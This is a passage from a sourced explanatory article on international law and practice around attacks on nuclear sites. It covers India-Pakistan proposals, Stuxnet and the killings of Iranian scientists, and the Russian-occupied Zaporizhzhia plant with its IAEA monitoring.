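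### Proposals to extend it

In January 1994 India proposed extending the ban to cities and economic targets. Pakistan objected that an agreement on nuclear targets would legitimise the weapons themselves, which neither country then admitted to having. It also objected on military grounds, because many of its cities and industries lie close to the Indian border and it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army. A promise to spare cities would have weakened Pakistan's nuclear threat without requiring India to move its tanks. Pakistan therefore asked India to pull back troops, long-range artillery, missiles and strike aircraft as part of the deal, and India declined. India tried again in October 1998, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan refused for similar reasons.

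In 2017 Dalton suggested a smaller addition, covering large dams, whose failure could also kill many civilians. Under the international definition he uses, a large dam is more than 15 metres high and holds more than 3 million cubic metres of water. India had 5,102 of these and Pakistan 163, so he proposed that each country list the same number, perhaps its 50 or 75 most dangerous. Both countries already report their dams to an international register, so secrecy would not be an obstacle. Dams in Kashmir would be a problem, though, because listing one might look like a claim to the land. India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty has since made the proposal harder to agree on, because control of the rivers is now part of the dispute.

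Dalton also wanted the two governments to warn each other of terrorist threats to the protected sites. They have occasionally shared such intelligence. But a warning can expose an informant, and the government that receives it may suspect the sender of preparing an alibi.

Mehmood would leave the agreement's text unchanged and add a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks. The words "any action aimed at causing" damage arguably cover malicious code already, so a joint statement to that effect might be enough. Spying on a plant's computers is harder to deal with, because an intruder who breaks in to steal files may also be preparing to do damage. Mehmood suggests the two sides discuss whether to tolerate espionage that stops short of this. He also proposes a standing commission to settle questions such as the status of undeclared and unfinished sites. Pakistan asked for something similar in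 the 1980s but dropped the request to get the treaty signed.

Akhtar and Neog warn that widening the treaty could endanger what already works, because they credit much of its success to its narrow scope. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian diplomat who took part in the exchange in the late 1990s, would like other countries to build on it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told NDTV that such arrangements cannot simply be copied elsewhere, because each region has its own security concerns and technology. When India and Pakistan made their promise, each had valuable installations within range of the other's aircraft, which is not true of many pairs of rivals.

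## Sabotage, killings of scientists and Stuxnet in Iran, 2007–2024

India and Pakistan's agreement forbids "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation, which would include a saboteur's bomb. Iran had no such agreement with Israel or the United States. The IAEA's resolutions referred to armed attacks, and Article 56 of Protocol I applies only during an armed conflict. Between 2007 and 2024 no state openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants, but covert attackers damaged nuclear sites several times and killed at least five people linked to the nuclear programme or related research.

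Their main target was Natanz, a largely underground enrichment plant about 250 kilometres south of Tehran. The IAEA inspected the plant, so it fell within RES/533, the General Conference's 1990 resolution on safeguarded facilities. But in 2006 the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran had refused, saying it needed fuel for power stations. American officials doubted this, because Iran had only one power reactor and Russia supplied its fuel.

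### What Stuxnet damaged

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It made centrifuges at Natanz change speed until some apparently broke. The best-known account of its origins is a June 2012 New York Times report, reprinted for law students in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015). Participants in the operation told the newspaper that American and Israeli agencies developed the worm together. Planning began in 2006, when President Bush saw few good options for dealing with Iran. The first attacks came in 2008, and President Obama later ordered more. Neither government had admitted a role by 2013 (Lennard, 2013, *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers*), and neither has officially done so since.

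IAEA inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009. By February 2010 Iran had stopped using about 1,000 of them, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, inferred that these machines had broken. Iran's centrifuges often failed, but Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought this was too many in too short a time for ordinary wear (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but did not claim proof. The New York Times also reported a loss of nearly 1,000, but dated it to the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped from Natanz and security researchers had found it. The inspectors' counts make the earlier date more likely, unless there were two waves of damage.

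Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in late 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Still, according to CCDCOE's legal analysis, *Stuxnet*, nobody had established physical damage. The inspectors' counts strongly suggest that some centrifuges broke, but they don't show the cause.

Nobody reported a release of radiation, which is unsurprising for an enrichment plant. But Stuxnet infected more than 60,000 computers elsewhere, over half of them in Iran. Some belonged to staff at the Bushehr power station, which was then preparing to start up. Iranian officials said the worm had not reached the control systems there. Its designers had apparently chosen a target where damage would endanger few bystanders, but then lost control of where the worm spread.

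### How long it delayed Iran

Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from almost nothing to Lennard's figure of three years. Officials in the Obama administration privately put it at 18 months to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security was more cautious in February 2011. It called the effect "significant", according to Dawn, but a passage quoted in Iran Times shows it found that the worm had only slowed the plant's expansion and had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

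Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran had installed far more centrifuges than it was running, so it could lose 1,000 and still enrich as much uranium as before. A longer delay is plausible only if it is measured by how many centrifuges Iran might otherwise have had. The Institute thought even this loss might hurt, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of that model. It had deployed 9,000, ordinary breakage had used up about 1,000, and Stuxnet accounted for another 1,000. But Iran had installed about 18,000 by 2015, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found more materials.

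The plant's efficiency also recovered. After the attack, Natanz's output of enriched uranium per unit of uranium fed in rose, and by October 2011 it was back at about its mid-2009 level (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011). A three-year delay is therefore hard to reconcile with Iran's output.

### The killings and the explosions

Over the same years, attackers killed scientists and engineers in and around Tehran. The first death blamed on Israel was that of the physicist Ardeshir Hosseinpour in January 2007. Iranian officials said he died from gas fumes, and nobody has established that it was murder. The later killings were plainly deliberate, but the evidence about who ordered them varies.

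| Date | What happened | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | A bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran | Iran hanged a man who had confessed on television to working for Israel |
| November 2010 | Car bombs killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari and wounded his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi | Iran blamed Israel and Western countries; no one claimed the attacks |
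| July 2011 | Gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad, an engineer | Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of his work; no one claimed the killing |
| January 2012 | A magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at Natanz | Iran blamed Israel and the United States; the United States denied any part |
| July 2020 | An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Iran called it sabotage; an unknown group claimed it; press reports blamed Israel |
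| November 2020 | Attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel called the head of a weapons programme | Iran told the UN of "serious indications of Israeli responsibility" |
| April 2021 | A power failure at Natanz damaged centrifuges | Iran blamed Israel and named a suspect who had fled; Israeli media credited Israel's spy agency, Mossad |
| June 2021 | A drone attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Iran first said it had foiled the attack, then blamed Israel |

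The Algemeiner's *Is Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (2020) reported that Israel officially had a "no comment policy" on the killings. Iran's evidence is weak where it rests on confessions. One man who had confessed on television to a part in the killings later left the country and said that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. The best evidence against Israel comes from Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of Mossad. In a television interview in June 2021, he described the damaged halls at Natanz with evident familiarity and came close to claiming responsibility. He did not confirm that Israel had killed Fakhrizadeh, but said that a scientist who threatened Israelis should change profession or stop existing. Israel was therefore very likely responsible for the attacks of 2020 and 2021. It was probably also responsible for the earlier killings, though these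 are less well documented.

The power failure at Natanz did more harm than the term suggests because it also cut the backup supply, so the centrifuges stopped abruptly. David Albright of the Institute said in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that centrifuges have to slow down gradually, or vibration can tear them apart. A power cut at an enrichment plant mainly destroys machines, unlike one at a reactor.

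### The law on killing a scientist in peacetime

Fakhrizadeh was killed on a road near Tehran on 27 November 2020, apparently by a remote-controlled machine gun. According to Israel National News, Agnes Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a targeted killing abroad and "outside an armed conflict" violates both human rights law and the UN Charter.

The main human rights treaty forbids arbitrary killing but applies to people within a state's "jurisdiction". A government could argue that someone it shoots in another country was never within its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights has at times read the word almost that narrowly, while the UN's Human Rights Committee extends it to anyone whose life a state's actions foreseeably affect. Völkerrechtsblog's *One man’s martyr is another man’s malignant nuclear missile designer* prefers the broader reading,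 under which killing Fakhrizadeh could be lawful only if it was strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Even if he ran a weapons programme, there was no sign that it was about to produce a weapon.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that killing Fakhrizadeh broke the UN Charter's ban on force because the attackers chose him in order to change Iran's policy for years to come, which made the killing an act against the state. Some lawyers think that killing one person is too small an act to break the ban. Israel could not have claimed self-defence, because even a finished Iranian bomb would not have meant an imminent attack. But the same analysis holds that a single death is probably too little to be an "armed attack", so Iran had no right to respond with force. On this view, a state that kills scientists one at a time breaks the law without giving the victims' government the right to use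 force in response.

JNS's *The assassination of Iran's nuclear weapons czar was legal and justified* defends the killing on the grounds that Fakhrizadeh led a military organisation and worked on weapons that international law forbade Iran to have. It compares the operation to American drone strikes under a 2001 act of Congress. That comparison is weak support, because an act of Congress can't authorise force under international law. The argument from his military role is stronger, since the law of armed conflict allows one side to kill the other's soldiers. But ICRC's *Iran, The Targeted Killing of General Soleimani*, on the American killing of an Iranian commander in January 2020, sets out a stricter test, which requires such a killing to be lawful under every applicable body of law.

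Lawyers also disagree about whether the law of armed conflict covers the first shot of a conflict. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), critics fear that if it does, a state could kill a foreign officer in peacetime, without warning, and not violate his right to life. Even then, the argument would not apply to a university physicist such as Alimohammadi, because civilians generally keep that status when they do research for a weapons programme. The ICRC's guidance does record doubts about exceptional cases, such as the scientists who built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War.

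### How other governments reacted

The European Union and John Brennan, who ran the CIA under President Obama, both called Fakhrizadeh's killing a "criminal act", according to The Algemeiner. The United Arab Emirates also condemned it, two months after establishing relations with Israel. Criticism from a new partner of Israel is stronger evidence of a norm than criticism from Iran's friends. But the EU did not name a culprit in its statement, and the Trump administration did not condemn the killing.

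In January 2012, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton categorically denied American involvement in any act of violence inside Iran. The denial may have been carefully worded, since Stuxnet had broken centrifuges there without hurting anyone. It still suggests that American officials wanted to distance themselves from the killings.

The Security Council did not condemn any of the killings or acts of sabotage, although it had condemned the raid on Osirak. The lack of proof gave governments an easy reason not to get involved. They also reacted more strongly to deaths than to damaged machines. They objected to Fakhrizadeh's killing on the grounds of human rights and the danger of escalation, which would have applied equally to the murder of a general or a diplomat. These objections are evidence of a norm against assassination, but they provide little evidence about whether nuclear sites are off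 limits.

### Whether Stuxnet was a use of force

In 2009 NATO's cyber centre in Tallinn invited a group of lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations, and they published the Tallinn Manual in 2013. The manual is not binding, but governments often draw on it. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force. Their test was whether a cyber operation's scale and effects match those of a physical operation that would count as force, such as an agent smashing 1,000 centrifuges with a hammer.

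The experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack", which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force but gave little guidance on which uses qualify. Some of the experts thought the destruction of so much equipment was enough. A counterargument is that Stuxnet hurt nobody and was confined to one plant. Another question was whether a state that feared an Iranian bomb could claim self-defence before being attacked, which would excuse the operation even if it was an armed attack.

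Fidler (2013) reached a firmer conclusion by considering factors including the means, the damage and the purpose. The designers built the worm to break particular machines in a particular place, so he thought it plausible to call it an illegal use of force, an armed attack and even an act of aggression. The sceptics mostly dispute the facts. CCDCOE argued that a state's motive to harm Iran's programme is not legal proof that it did so. Governments have since published no evidence that would meet that objection.

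Most governments treat an armed attack as graver than a use of force, but the United States regards every use of force as an armed attack, Schmitt notes in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. By the American standard, if the Tallinn experts were right that Stuxnet was a use of force, Iran could lawfully have responded with force. Had the United States admitted responsibility, Iran could have cited the American position to justify such a response.

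Governments have been more willing to condemn hypothetical attacks on reactors. Three months after the New York Times report, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that a cyber operation that triggered a meltdown would probably be a use of force. According to *Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector* (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024), Britain, Switzerland and New Zealand have made similar statements about nuclear sites. Their examples involved meltdowns, disrupted cooling and widespread deaths, so these statements follow the same reasoning as Article 56. They leave the legal status of enrichment plants unclear. Dias and colleagues think that disabling centrifuges would at least violate a state's sovereignty, a breach that does not permit a forcible response.

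### Rules against cyberattacks on infrastructure

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Israel and Russia, agreed at the UN on a set of norms for cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not conduct or support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. All UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021. They are not legally binding, and the infrastructure norm covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law". Like the Charter wording that the United States proposed in 1982, this qualifier allows a government to endorse the text and continue an operation it considers lawful.

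It is also unclear whether an enrichment plant counts as critical infrastructure, because each government decides what to include. A power station almost certainly would, but in December 2015, five months after the experts reported, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied this and did not claim a right to attack power grids.

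Rule 140 in the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, from 2017, covers cyberattacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations during an armed conflict. It applies the customary duty of particular care rather than the near-absolute ban in Article 56. Stuxnet would have fallen outside the rule on two counts, because Natanz generates no electricity and no armed conflict was under way. The manual's first edition suggested that warring states could agree among themselves on an absolute ban, or extend protection to other sensitive facilities such as oil refineries.

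Dias and colleagues think a cyberattack is unlikely to cause a meltdown, because reactors have backup cooling and other safety systems. Thefts of information are more typical. In 2014, hackers, allegedly North Korean, stole reactor blueprints from South Korea's nuclear operator. In June 2017, destructive malware that spread out of Ukraine disabled the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. Dias and colleagues think this probably counted as an attack under the law of armed conflict. The malware was not obviously aimed at Chernobyl, since it struck companies around the world, but that is a poor excuse because the law requires attackers to take precautions.

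After six rounds of expert groups and two open working groups, governments agreed in July 2025 to make the UN talks permanent by setting up a standing forum, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* recounts. The General Assembly endorsed the working group's final report in Resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, is to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries, with a plenary every year and a review every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

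The first meetings of the UN Global Mechanism resembled the Geneva talks of the 1980s. In March 2026 Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, and delegates left without agreeing on one, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full session in July. The European Union emphasised practical cooperation, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Opening remarks in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* listed critical infrastructure and artificial intelligence among the subjects to address. Two smaller groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. A specific rule on nuclear sites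 would be a modest addition to the 2015 norms, but the dispute over the agenda makes a treaty unlikely soon.

### Whether secrecy shows respect for a norm

The attackers in Iran denied or refused to discuss nearly everything. Denial is one sign of stigma, but they also had good practical reasons for secrecy. Stuxnet worked only while Iranian engineers didn't suspect it, and one of its architects told the New York Times that the plan was for the engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Secrecy also made it easier for Iran not to retaliate, as it had for Syria after the bombing of Al Kibar.

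The silence after Stuxnet was exposed is more revealing, because there was no longer any surprise to protect. The New York Times reported that Obama worried an American admission would help other countries or hackers justify attacks of their own. He was concerned about a norm, even though his own government was breaking the rule he wanted others to follow. He was apparently thinking of cyberattacks in general, not attacks on nuclear sites. In the published accounts, officials preferred the worm to bombing because bombing could start a war, and there is no sign that they considered an enrichment plant off limits.

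During the Cold War, the United States plotted covertly to assassinate foreign leaders and rarely admitted it, even when journalists or investigators exposed the plots, according to Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* Later American governments that bombed a leader's compound said that his death would have been inadvertent. They worked around the norm without claiming a right to ignore it. The Israeli hints of 2021 were more open, since a retired spy chief advertised what he had done by joking on television about a wrecked plant. Israel also announced that it had killed Iranian scientists during the open war of June 2025, so its earlier silence probably came more from a wish to avoid war than from shame.

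The Nicaragua judgment showed that a practice does not create a new legal right if no state claims one. Because the attacks on Iran were secret, no government has claimed a right to sabotage enrichment plants. Twenty years of covert attacks have therefore not made them lawful, although the prohibition remains of little use to Iran.

### What sabotage achieved compared with strikes

The raid on Osirak killed eleven people and destroyed Iraq's only large reactor in one afternoon. Stuxnet killed nobody and put about a ninth of the centrifuges at Natanz out of service, and Iran replaced them. Much of the difference in damage comes from the design of the sites. A reactor is a single large object that takes years to build, whereas an enrichment plant has thousands of small machines that a country can make itself. Saboteurs therefore had to attack repeatedly, and the Iranians learned something each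 time about how they had got in.

Sabotage had the advantage of not starting a war, but it appears to have drawn retaliation. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, a magnetic bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi, and Israel blamed Iran. That August, malware wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, an attack that American officials attributed to Iran. We can only guess whether the malware attack was revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran's enemies had shown that such attacks were possible and that the attackers would face few consequences.

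Supporters of the covert campaign argue that it gave sanctions and diplomacy time to work. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and ship out nearly all its enriched uranium. The agreement took some 13,000 centrifuges out of use, many more than any act of sabotage had. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, or at least kept Israel from bombing during the talks. But Iran's stock of centrifuges had doubled in the meantime, which suggests that the delay was modest.

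The attacks of 2020 and 2021 came after the United States had left that agreement, and Iran responded by speeding up its nuclear programme. Within weeks of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. Days after the power failure of April 2021, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, for the first time. By November 2024 it had about 182 kilograms of uranium at that level, enough for four bombs if enriched further. Iran had other reasons to do this, including American sanctions and a wish for bargaining power, but the pattern resembles Iraq's after Osirak. Two months after the explosion of July 2020, Iran announced that it would replace the assembly hall with one inside a mountain near Natanz.

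The attack at Karaj also deprived the inspectors of information. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras in the workshop and damaged another. Iran took all four down and suggested that the saboteurs might have used them, a suspicion the IAEA's Rafael Grossi called absurd. Iran did not let the agency install new cameras until December but restarted production in the meantime, so for several months the inspectors could not tell how many centrifuge parts it was making or where they went.

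## The occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, its monitors and the five principles, 2022–2026

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine is Europe's largest, with six reactors. Russian troops captured it on 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion began, and still held it in November 2026. Russia wanted to keep the plant, unlike the saboteurs in Iran, who had wanted to break machines. Since the capture, the danger has come as much from running a nuclear site on a front line as from any single strike.

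### The seizure

On the first day of the invasion, Russian forces took the closed Chernobyl plant. They kept one shift of workers on duty for almost four weeks before letting some of them go home, and withdrew at the end of March. On 1 March Russia informed the IAEA that its forces controlled the area around Zaporizhzhia, a working plant. Three nights later, shells hit the site and started a fire, but no essential equipment failed and no radiation escaped. *Attacks on nuclear installations in Ukraine and the response missions* describes the shelling as the first direct military attack on a large operating nuclear power station.

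Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors but needed a Russian commander's approval, and the Russians cut almost all communication with the plant. The operators shut down the last working reactor in September 2022. In October President Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property. Fedchenko and colleagues know of no earlier case of a state occupying a nuclear power station and then annexing it. The nearest precedent is a research reactor in Sevastopol, which Russia claimed along with the rest of Crimea in 2014.

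Article 56 of Protocol I applied to this war, but it mainly covers attacks, and soldiers who hold a plant are not attacking it once the shooting stops. The general law of occupation requires an occupier to preserve public property and forbids it to mistreat civilians, but its drafters did not have reactors in mind.

Russia says it is protecting the station from Ukrainian shelling, and Article 56 does allow defensive guards. Ukraine told the Security Council in May 2023 that Russia kept about 500 soldiers and 50 heavy weapons there, with munitions and explosives in three turbine buildings. Britain described new images of sandbagged fighting positions on the roofs of several reactor buildings. Both statements appear in the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles*.

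In practice, Article 56 protects whoever holds the plant, including an invader. If Ukraine was right, Russia was breaking the rules, but Ukraine still could not freely shoot back, because Article 56 also restricts attacks on weapons beside a reactor. Ukraine also could not rely on the exception for plants that supply power to military operations, since Zaporizhzhia generated no electricity after September 2022.

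### The seven pillars

On 2 March 2022, two days before the seizure, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave the agency's Board seven conditions for keeping nuclear sites safe in wartime, which he called pillars. He drew them from the agency's existing standards and guidance. The IAEA (2022) did not specify who should meet them, so the right-hand column below is an inference about who could meet each one at an occupied plant.

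| Pillar | Who could meet it at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Reactors, fuel pools and waste stores stay physically intact | Both armies |
| All safety and security systems work at all times | Russia, which controls maintenance, and both armies |
| Staff can do their duties and make decisions without undue pressure | Mainly Russia, but also anyone who attacks staff |
| The site has secure power from the grid | Both armies |
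| Supplies and transport can get in and out | Both armies |
| Radiation monitoring and emergency plans work on and off the site | Russia on the site, and both governments around it |
| The plant can communicate reliably with the regulator and others | Russia |

In September 2022 the Board found that all seven pillars had been compromised at Zaporizhzhia. They were a useful checklist for the inspectors, but they describe the conditions for a safe plant rather than the actions a commander should avoid.

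### The five principles

That same month Grossi proposed a protection zone around the plant. He discussed it with President Zelensky in Kyiv and with Putin in St Petersburg, and in December he still expected an agreement soon. In January 2023 the head of Ukraine's nuclear power company dismissed the idea as unrealistic. Russia blamed Ukraine for refusing to rule out shelling the plant. Ukraine had reason to be reluctant, because a zone without a Russian withdrawal could have secured Russia's hold on the plant.

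On 30 May 2023 Grossi put something more modest to the Security Council. The IAEA text of his speech lists five principles:

- Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it. This applies to Ukraine's artillery and drones as well as to any Russian guns on the site, and it covers staff as well as reactors and spent fuel.
- Nobody should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, such as rocket launchers and tanks, or soldiers who could attack from it. Only Russia was in a position to do this.
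- Neither side should put the plant's off-site power at risk, and both should make every effort to keep it available.
- Equipment essential to safety should be protected from attack and sabotage. Ukraine and Russia must both avoid damaging it, and Russia, as the occupier, must guard it.
- Neither side should do anything that undermines the other four.

The five principles are stricter than Article 56 in several ways. A strike breaks the first principle even if it could not release radiation, and there is no exception for a plant that supplies power to an army. The principles also explicitly cover the staff and the power supply. But they have no legal force of their own, the Council did not vote on them, and none of them requires Russia to leave the plant. The second principle is open to dispute because almost any armed guard could also take part in an attack.

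Neither Russia nor Ukraine plainly accepted the principles. Russia's ambassador said that they matched measures Russia had long been taking. RFE/RL noted that this was not an explicit commitment. Ukraine's ambassador said that his country would never do anything that could lead to a nuclear incident at the plant. He wanted the principles to include a Russian withdrawal, guaranteed power from Ukrainian-held territory and a safe corridor for staff. Brazil asked both countries to confirm individually that they would comply. A week later, in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that the principles had received "very clear expressions of support". That was accurate for most Council members, but less so for Russia and Ukraine, whose armies had to comply.

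### What the monitors can see

The IAEA has kept experts at the plant since September 2022, after months of negotiation with Russia and Ukraine in which France took part. At first they served in teams of four. The agency regards the plant as Ukrainian, so replacements had to come from Ukrainian-held territory and cross the front line. Each handover needed both armies to hold their fire along the route. A handover in February 2023 was nearly a month late. In December 2024 a drone hit an IAEA vehicle during a rotation, without hurting anyone. In March 2025, after another long delay, a team travelled through Russian-held territory for the first time, and Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty.

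By November 2026 the plant was expecting its 37th team of monitors. The Russian-run management said teams normally changed about every two months if conditions allowed, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online.

The monitors can check the power supply, inspect equipment, measure radiation and count staff. They can also test some accusations. Members of the first mission saw Russian military trucks in two turbine halls. In May 2023 Ukraine said that Russia had mined the plant's perimeter, and in July monitors saw mines between the inner and outer fences. That month Zelensky said that Russian troops had placed objects resembling explosives on two reactor buildings. Russia let the monitors onto those roofs about a month later, in August. They found no explosives, but someone could have removed them before the inspection.

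Russia has kept the monitors out of other places for longer. At the May 2023 Council meeting, Malta complained that Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, had not let them into the neighbouring thermal power station, which had supplied the reactors with backup power, despite assurances. In January 2024 the agency reported that its experts had been unable to enter three reactor halls for two weeks.

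After the Council meeting, the monitors also began reporting to Grossi on compliance with the five principles, and he promised to publicise any breaches, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia principles 'step in right direction'*. Attacks from outside are much harder for the monitors to investigate, because they cannot visit the place where a drone was launched.

### The drone hits of April 2024

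On 7 April 2024 drones struck the site, and at least one hit the dome of a reactor building. The monitors examined the damage and saw the remains of drones. The strikes did not breach the containment, and Grossi said the damage had not compromised nuclear safety. He still called the attack a clear violation of the five principles.

Russia blamed Ukraine, but Ukrainian military intelligence denied responsibility and accused Russia of staging the strikes. Either account could be true. Ukraine had the drones and a reason to harass Russian troops at the plant, while Russia had a reason to make Ukraine look reckless to the Western governments that armed it. Grossi did not say who was responsible.

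### Attacks on staff

Most of the deaths reported in 2026 were of people on their way to work or in Energodar, where many of the staff live. The plant reported that drone attacks on 12 July injured or killed people in Energodar, including workers, and that attacks the next day hit homes, grocery stores, the fire station and the hospital. The IAEA's team saw smoke in the direction of the hospital. On 14 July a drone attacked a vehicle carrying staff but injured no one.

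On 15 July, according to Rosatom, a drone killed the plant's chief engineer, Alexander Yakovlev, and his driver in their vehicle at the edge of the industrial site. Grossi condemned "the reported incident" as an unacceptable attack on the plant and its management. World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reported that the IAEA attributed the news to Russia and did not name an attacker.

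In November the IAEA reported that a drone had killed another plant employee, days after a similar death, and that a strike the same day had killed a worker at the thermal station. Grossi again condemned the attacks, according to UNN's *An employee of the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant was killed*. The plant's management had counted 12 dead employees between April and late October. The Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru put the count at 15 by 19 November in *Гросси объяснил, почему МАГАТЭ не называет виновных в атаках на ЗАЭС* (2026), a report on why the IAEA does not name a culprit. Both totals come from the Russian side, but the IAEA's statements support the reports of some individual deaths.

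Russian officials say that Ukraine is systematically hunting the staff. Russia has little apparent reason to kill the engineers who run a station it wants to keep, so Ukraine probably carried out at least some of these attacks. It may not have been aiming at plant workers, since Energodar also holds Russian troops. But in October 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence had announced that a car bomb had killed the plant's head of security and called him a war criminal, without explicitly claiming responsibility. At least some Ukrainian officials evidently regard people who help to run the occupation as legitimate targets. Under the law of armed conflict, a chief engineer is normally a civilian, whoever employs him.

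Ukraine, in turn, accuses Russia of abducting and torturing staff. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, named three detained employees, one held since 2022, and said two had reportedly been tortured. In July Ukraine's prosecutor general announced sentences for six commanders of the Russian National Guard for shelling the plant. The conduct each government alleges against the other would violate the third pillar, because frightened operators are more likely to make mistakes.

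### Whether the IAEA should name culprits

Grossi said in 2024 that the agency would need "indisputable evidence" of where a weapon had come from before it could blame anyone. He repeated the argument in November 2026, when Russian journalists asked why he would not blame Ukraine. Inspectors can judge only what they can verify independently, he said, though they also pass on reports they cannot verify (TASS's *Grossi says not IAEA's job to assign blame for attacks on ZNPP*).

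Neutrality helps the IAEA keep its monitors at the plant, because Russia can lock them out and either army can make their journey impossible. Without them, outsiders would have little except the accounts of two warring governments to judge the plant's condition. Neutral wording also attracts wider support. China voted against the Board's resolutions condemning Russia in 2022, but it endorsed the five principles, which contain no accusations.

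Grossi promised to publicise violations, but the IAEA has reported them without naming the violators, so each government can treat the same statement as a criticism of the other. The policy is also less even-handed than it seems, because the agency often hears of an attack from the Russian-run plant. When the IAEA repeats the plant's report and condemns the attack, readers get one side's account, even if it doesn't name the attacker.

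Both governments are dissatisfied with the IAEA. Rosatom's chief executive has criticised the agency's neutral statements about killings that he attributes to Western weapons. The Associated Press' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post* (2026) reports that Ukraine objected in November 2026 when Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, a Russian nuclear regulator under Ukrainian sanctions, as one of his deputies. These complaints suggest what the agency would lose by taking sides, though they do not prove that it has struck the right balance.

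The IAEA could take a middle course and report the direction of fire without naming an army, where the physical evidence allows. Monitors from the OSCE, a European security organisation, often did this before 2022 after examining shell craters in eastern Ukraine. Direction is less informative for drones, which can turn in flight and approach from any side. It would be better still to give the job to a separate body, so that the IAEA's resident experts did not risk expulsion for its findings. Protocol I's fact-finding commission would be a natural choice, but Russia no longer accepts it.

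### Votes in Vienna and New York

Governments have been more willing than the IAEA's staff to name Russia. The Board condemned the invasion on 3 March 2022 by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China against. Russian troops stormed the plant that night, which Britain later called blatant disregard for the Board's will (UK government's *UK statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors* (2022)). In September the Board called on Russia to end its actions at the plant, again with 26 votes in favour. That month the General Conference urged all states to refrain from attacks "in the vicinity of" peaceful nuclear facilities. This wording suited Zaporizhzhia, where power lines and staff were outside the plant's fence.

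In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document of the NPT review conference. The draft expressed concern about military activity near Ukraine's nuclear plants and stressed the importance of Ukrainian control over them. Russia objected to those passages as political. Because the document needed consensus, one party to the fighting could prevent the treaty's members from jointly criticising the occupation.

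The UN General Assembly cannot be blocked in this way. In October 2022, 143 states rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including the one that contains the plant. In July 2024, a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from the plant passed by 99 votes to 9, with 60 abstentions. Many states had by then grown wary of voting on the war at all, so the smaller majority does not necessarily mean that they cared less about reactors than about borders.

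At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026, 63 of about 180 members voted for a similar text led by Canada, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha*. In a joint statement, 49 states and the European Union, presumably including many of the same countries, called for the release of the detained staff. Russia dismissed the resolution as legally void, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026). Most of these votes condemned the occupation. They offer little evidence about who fired a particular drone, and they put no comparable pressure on Ukraine over attacks on staff.

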